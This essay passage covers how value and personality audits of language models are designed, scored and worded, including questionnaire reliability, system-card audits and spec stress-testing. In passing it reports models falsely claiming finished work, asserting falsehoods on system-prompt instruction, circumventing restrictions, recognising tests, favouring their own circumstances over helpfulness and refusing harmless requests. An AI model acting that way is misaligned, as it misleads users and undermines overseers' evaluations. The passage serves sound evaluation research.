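Rewording the prompts changed the questionnaire scores more than the scenario scores. Across five versions of each prompt, the standard deviation of a value's score averaged 9.3% of its mean for the questionnaire and 2.5% for the scenario decisions. However, each value appeared in about 6,000 scenario questions but only a handful of questionnaire items, so averaging removed far more variation from the scenario scores. The result therefore doesn't establish that single decisions vary less than single ratings when prompts are reworded.

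The number of answer options may matter too. *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 40-item questionnaire with six options per item and 1,613 scenarios with two options each. Over ten identical repeats, Llama-3-8B gave more than one answer to 77.5% of the questionnaire items and 29.3% of the scenarios. Mistral-7B almost never changed its answer to either, but with small changes to the prompts it kept its original questionnaire answer only about a fifth of the time. A model choosing at random would match its earlier answer one time in six with six options and half the time with two, so questions with fewer options look more stable.

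### Studies in which scores did better

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-control, followed by tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyped associations, honesty about their own confidence, and deference to a user's opinion. About 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance, so the scores may carry some information. But only 52% of the significant associations ran in the direction found in people, so anyone who interpreted the scores as human scores would predict the wrong direction about half the time.

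The largest Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, did much better than the rest. Its associations ran in the human direction 82% of the time, significantly more often than chance. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from chance. Even if no model truly beat chance, 12 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result 46% of the time, so the Qwen result needs replication.

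The figures for each model come from comparing 27 runs of that model, apparently with the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations. The two conversations in a run then share little except the model and settings such as the system prompt and temperature, and Han and colleagues adjusted for both of those settings. This makes both the many failures and the one success hard to interpret.

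Their experiment with assigned characters is more informative. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had little consistent effect on how often they gave way to a user. Similarly, Kocielnik's team later found that steering models with directions built from trait descriptions changed their self-reports but not their choices in games. Serapio-García and colleagues did find that assigned traits showed up in text the models wrote, but the same prompt shaped both the text and the test answers. Their result therefore provides little evidence about models without an assigned role.

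Fitted preferences have predicted behaviour better than these self-descriptions, with a moderate correlation with lying in *The MASK Benchmark*. That correlation is across different models, so some broader difference in their training could explain both their preferences and how honestly they behave.

### Whether people do any better

Defenders of questionnaires can reply that people's attitudes also predict single acts poorly. Suppose a questionnaire correlates at 0.6 with general honesty. If behaviour in each situation depends on general honesty as weakly as it did among the children Hartshorne and May studied, general honesty correlates at 0.45 with behaviour in one situation and at 0.91 with the total over 20 situations. The questionnaire would then correlate at 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 with behaviour in one situation and at 0.6 × 0.91 = 0.55 with the total. So a questionnaire could correlate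 weakly with one task and still be useful.

This reply helps less than it seems to, because the studies of models already average over many responses. Averaging cancels what is specific to a situation only if the situations differ. The 200 housing enquiries that Jung and colleagues used are variations on one request, so averaging over them does not remove the effects specific to housing advice. Contreras's 20 prompts are more varied, but self-reported caution did not predict the average over them either.

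Questionnaire scores were also more predictive for people than for language models in the one direct comparison that used realistic responses. Song and colleagues found that human participants' scores predicted which of the ready-made responses they would rate as similar to their own thinking. This held even for participants whose data the researchers had not used to link responses to values. These ratings are still self-reports, however, so they are not evidence about what those people would do.

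A stronger reply is that the behavioural tasks have item-specific variance too. If two tests of honest behaviour correlate at only 0.2, even a perfect measure of general honesty would correlate with each at about 0.45. Jung and colleagues used one task per test, so they could not estimate this limit. A low limit can explain a correlation near zero, but not the negative correlations they found. In Contreras's data, the correlation for guardedness rose from −0.14 to 0.35 when he counted only the four prompts aimed at that trait, while the one for responsiveness fell from 0.18 to −0.42. Both changes could be due to chance, and the ratings of responsiveness on its four prompts had a reliability of about zero. Until researchers know whether different behavioural tests of a trait agree with one another, they cannot tell how much of a weak correlation is due to the questionnaire.

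Questionnaire scores can also correlate weakly with behaviour when models describe themselves accurately. All 25 models in Contreras's study rejected the deferential description of themselves, with average scores below 2 on the five-point scale. If all of them do use their own judgement, their self-reports are accurate, but the scores differ too little to predict which model defers most. A rating of 4 out of 5 for caution doesn't correspond to any particular number of refusals, so checking accuracy would require claims that researchers can compare directly with behaviour, such as a model's estimate of how many of 100 borderline requests it would refuse.

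## Designing a value audit and wording its claims

A model's estimate of how many borderline requests it would refuse is useful because people can check it, and a value audit's conclusions should be just as easy to check. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) note in *Personality Without Persons?* that people increasingly use human personality inventories to compare language models and to inform claims about governing them. The amount of evidence such a claim needs depends on its exact content.

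Suppose an auditor puts the same 40 questions about honesty to a model in each of five tasks, and the model gives the honest answer 176 times out of 200. The auditor might then make any of four claims:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | Commonest overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model answers these items | "It answered honestly in 176 of these 200 cases." | The items, settings and scoring rules; repeated runs; a check on the scoring | Dropping the word "these" |
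| Where it stands on a dimension | "It is high in honesty." | Items that vary together across many models; controls for response styles; reliability over new items and contexts | Naming a dimension after a total |
| How it differs from another model or version | "It is more honest than the last version." | The same items, contexts and judge for both; a margin of error for the difference | Treating a gap in one context as general |
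| How it will act in use | "It will tell customers the truth about refunds." | Behaviour in realistic versions of the task; predictions that hold in new cases; monitoring after release | Treating a self-description as a forecast |

Only the claim about a model's position always requires a value dimension. An auditor who runs a model through 500 realistic refund conversations can forecast how it will handle refunds without knowing whether honesty about refunds correlates with other kinds of honesty. The auditor needs the dimension to draw conclusions from those conversations about how the model will handle expense claims.

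Published claims often go further than the evidence. Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes the framework from Serapio-García's team as the "first scientifically validated" personality test framework for popular chatbots. The team words its claims more cautiously in its own journal article.

Negative claims can also be too strong. The first version of the 25-model study was titled *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior* (Contreras, 2026). The later title mentions only a gap between self-report and behaviour, which better fits the uncertain results for boldness and verbosity.

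### More contexts or more questions

An auditor with a budget of 200 answers per model has to decide how to spend them. The variance decomposition used earlier for rewording can help, with deployment contexts in place of wordings. Suppose the shares of variance are 0.10 for the model, 0.40 for model × item, 0.10 for model × context and 0.40 for the remainder. These shares are invented. The reliability of a model's average is then

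reliability = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40/items + 0.10/contexts + 0.40/answers)

With 200 items in one context, this is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.002 + 0.10 + 0.002) = 0.10/0.204 = 0.49

With 40 items in each of five contexts, it is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.002) = 0.10/0.132 = 0.76

The number of answers is the same in both designs. Even unlimited questions in a single context would raise reliability only to 0.50, because the model's reaction to that context affects every answer. Reaching 0.90 would take at least nine contexts, however many questions the auditor asked in each.

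The auditor could raise reliability further by writing 40 new questions for each context. The average would then cover 200 different items, and reliability would be 0.10/0.124, or 0.81. But a low score in one context could come from either the task or its questions. Repeating some questions in every context would help distinguish the two.

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) already varies the context, presenting 55 items from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet both as direct survey questions and as scenarios in which a user asks for advice. If an auditor compared many models this way and the invented shares held, adding the advice scenarios would raise reliability from 0.47 to 0.62.

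The formula assumes that the tested contexts are a fair sample of the contexts that matter. Five kinds of writing task are not a fair sample for a model that will mostly edit code, so high reliability across them would not help predict how the model behaves when editing code.

A question that every model answers the same way also cannot distinguish between models. *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of one of Anthropic's evaluation methods, describes a way to avoid such questions. Anthropic's constitution sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. An investigator model receives 40 areas of the constitution in which the guidance differs from what any well-behaved model would do by default. It then builds scenarios that force a choice between the guidance and the default behaviour.

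### Reporting the spread

The 176 honest answers in the first example might break down by task as 38, 38, 38, 37 and 25, each out of 40. The average is 88%, but in one task the model was honest only 62.5% of the time. If that task is customer service, a retailer needs the lower figure. An audit should therefore give the result for every context and name the worst one.

A margin of error around the 88% describes only how precisely the auditor has estimated the average. It can be narrow even when the model behaves very differently from one task to the next.

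Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports one such spread for its models' statements about their own situation. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, Mythos 5.1's average rating of its feelings about its circumstances is 4.41, and Opus 5's is 4.66. Interviewers who led the model in a positive direction got higher ratings than those who led it in a negative direction, by 0.69 points for Mythos 5.1 and 0.58 for Opus 5.

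The interviewer's effect is more than twice the gap between the two models, but it shifts both models in the same direction and by similar amounts. If leading interviewers moved each model equally far above and below its average, Opus 5 would stay ahead with either kind of leading interviewer. The comparison between the models is therefore more secure than a claim about how positive either one is.

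### A profile of items or a single score

A single score makes sense when the items vary together, mistakes on them are about equally serious, and the reader wants to rank models. An item profile, which reports the answers separately, is better when any of those conditions fails. A poor person-fit statistic is one warning sign, because it means the score describes that model badly.

The system card reports results that a single honesty score would hide. In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than previously released models. It invented less about what users had sent it and less often claimed to have finished work that it hadn't. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed a system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) that told it to assert something it knew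 to be false.

These results would cancel out in a single honesty score, although they matter to different people. A programmer wants to know whether a model falsely claims to have finished its work. A customer of a company that writes its own system prompt has more reason to worry about the other result.

An average can also hide one dangerous answer. Suppose a judge scores 200 answers from 0 to 10 for safety. One model gets 10 on 199 of them and 0 on the last because it helps a user poison someone. Another gets 9 on every answer because it is a little careless with warnings. Their averages are 9.95 and 9.00, so the model that helped the poisoner ranks higher. For severe harms, an audit should set a minimum score for each item and report every failure alongside the average.

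Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, try to offer both a score and a profile. They scored ten models on 809 behaviours, some desirable and some harmful, in 48,540 simulated conversations. The rankings changed with the age of the simulated users and the weight given to each part, so it is useful that readers can trace each total back to the separate measures and transcripts on the public site.

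The models' rates of avoiding harmful behaviour differed by up to 38.6 percentage points, while their rates of showing desirable behaviour differed by up to 15.9. A simple average of the two rates would therefore rank models mostly by how well they avoid harm, and readers couldn't tell this from the average alone.

Item profiles have their own weakness because they test each item only a few times. The ImpactBench total works out to six conversations for each model and behaviour. A model that avoids a harmful behaviour in all six could still show it in up to 39% of such conversations, at the 95% confidence level. A single result in an 809-item profile is therefore a reason to run more tests and seldom a finding in itself.

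### What a system card measures

A system card is a developer's published report on its tests of a new model. The audit in Anthropic's September 2026 card consists of about 4,100 sessions per model. In each session, an investigator model probes the target model in a simulated scenario, and a judge model scores the result on several dozen dimensions, including warmth, deception and support for users' autonomy.

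The judge scores nearly every session on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are often hard to interpret because they depend on the mix of scenarios, and calls them "valuable primarily for comparing models". In the table's terms, the scores support claims about differences between models better than claims about position.

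This averaging also dilutes rare problems. If only 41 of the 4,100 sessions give a model a chance to commit fraud, and its fraud score rises by five points in each, the overall average rises by 0.05. A reader would need the average over those 41 sessions to see the five-point rise.

For claims about how a model behaves in deployment, Anthropic's published list of the audit's blind spots is as important as the scores. The audit has limited coverage of very long conversations, teams of several models, and languages other than English. Its simulated computers can also have flaws that show the model it is being tested.

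Some behaviours are too rare for an audit of this kind to measure reliably. Anthropic's monitoring of internal traffic found Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If a behaviour occurs in one session in 10,000, an audit of 4,100 independent sessions has about a two-in-three chance of missing it. An audit can improve the odds by choosing scenarios likely to provoke the behaviour, but then its results don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of investigations could characterise the rarest behaviours well.

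The card also reports a direct measure of preferences. Anthropic wrote families of tasks that differ in one property, such as harmfulness, and recorded how often a model chose each task over a fixed reference set. The slope of that rate shows how much the model's preference changes as the property increases. Because the other properties stay the same, the slope is better evidence of what drives a choice than a ranking of unrelated tasks. Like every earlier Claude model tested, Mythos 5.1 preferred less harmful tasks. It stood out for preferring tasks with higher stakes.

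In another test, models chose between changes to their own circumstances, such as being able to end a conversation, and improvements in how helpful they were to users. Mythos 5.1 chose the change to its own circumstances 25% of the time. When Anthropic excluded responses in which the model reasoned that the change would benefit users, the figure fell to 13%. Reporting the 25% as a measure of self-interest would therefore conflate self-interest with a motive to help users. The 13% is also uncertain, because it relies on the model's stated reasons.

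Anthropic words its result on the constitution more carefully than many published value scores are worded. On endorsement of that document, Mythos 5.1's answers averaged 8.2 out of 10, against 8.0 for Mythos 5. The company says it mainly measures stated endorsement and makes no strong claims about the values a model would hold on reflection.

### An audit without a dimension

Auditors can find important differences between models without assuming that any value dimension exists. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did so in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* while looking for faults in model specifications, the documents that say how developers want their models to behave. They reasoned that models will respond differently from one another where a specification contradicts itself or leaves room for interpretation.

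The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values that Huang's team had found in Claude's conversations. Language models then wrote requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a user about to address the company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. They also produced versions in which the user already leans towards one of the values. After removing failed attempts, they had over 410,000 requests, including a more varied subset of about 300,000.

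Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to each request. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each of the request's two values, from 0 for a response that strongly opposes the value to 6 for one that strongly favours it. A model then scored every response on each scale. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the twelve scores, taken for whichever value gives the larger figure. If six models score 5 and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is the threshold for high disagreement.

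The researchers calculate this number separately for each request, so it doesn't depend on whether a model that favours candour in one request also favours it in the next. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

They then had three models judge whether the responses of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. By majority vote, all five responses were non-compliant or ambiguous for 9.7% of the requests with high disagreement among the OpenAI models, compared with 0.7% of those with low disagreement. Disagreement is therefore a good guide to where a specification needs work. But the judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also overstates the result by calling all of the 9.7% violations, since that figure includes ambiguous cases.

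Because the method measures disagreement, it also misses any mistake that all twelve models share. It can miss a single bad response too. When eleven models score 5 and one scores 0, the standard deviation is only about 1.4, which is below the threshold. The researchers therefore counted outliers separately. Grok 4 had the most, partly because it accepted requests that other models treated as harmful, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second most, partly because it refused harmless ones.

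Zhang and colleagues also report that Claude models favoured "ethical responsibility" more than the others did, and that OpenAI's models favoured efficiency. The requests were selected because the models disagreed about them, so these patterns don't describe typical use. In a summary of the study, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two further sources of bias. The list of values came from Claude's conversations, and the judges were mainly Claude models.

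### Comparing versions over time

A developer that updates a model usually wants to know whether anything has changed, so the auditor should run both versions on the same items, in the same contexts and with the same judge. Reusing the old version's published score isn't safe, because an updated judge can give the same model a different score.

Equal totals can hide changes in individual answers. If the old and new versions both give 176 honest answers out of 200, the new one may still have become dishonest on 12 items and honest on 12 others. If it instead becomes dishonest on 18 items and honest on 6, its total falls to 164. When changes in both directions are equally likely, a split at least this uneven happens by chance only about 2% of the time, so the fall is probably real for these items. Running the old version twice would show how many answers change without any update. If most of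 the 18 newly dishonest answers are in customer service, the report should say so rather than claim a general decline in honesty.

A model's measured values can also improve because it has become better at recognising tests. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports better adherence to the constitution and more resistance to misuse than in Sonnet 4.6. The new version also speculated significantly more often that it was being tested, and its internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. Still, an auditor can't assume that the full improvement will carry over to users, and should check it against records of real use.

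### Whether dimension scores belong in audits

The best argument for dimension scores is that nobody can read all of a model's responses. Anthropic proposes measuring a model's position on its four value axes before and after release, to flag unexpected shifts and to look for profiles that go with problem behaviour. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which presents a toolkit for measuring models' personality traits, similarly argues that better measurement could make drifts in those traits more visible. Its example is an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick whose wordy, emoji-heavy style raised concerns on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models.

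A score suits this work because large samples can reveal small shifts between versions. About 1,600 conversations with each version give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. A developer with millions of users can easily collect that many, but it has to account for changes in what people ask.

The argument against scoring models on value dimensions is that people stop looking further once they see a reassuring number. Anthropic's four axes leave out most of the variation in Claude's expressed values, so a new version could change a great deal while scoring the same on all four. Buyers who see a score named "honesty" may also assume that the model will be honest in their own application, which few audits have tested.

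These objections weigh heavily against using a score to approve a model, but much less against using it as an alarm. When the score changes, someone can read the answers behind it to find out why, and a false alarm wastes only some reading time. An unchanged score is no reason to skip the transcripts, because opposite changes can cancel out and the most serious failures may be too rare to affect it.
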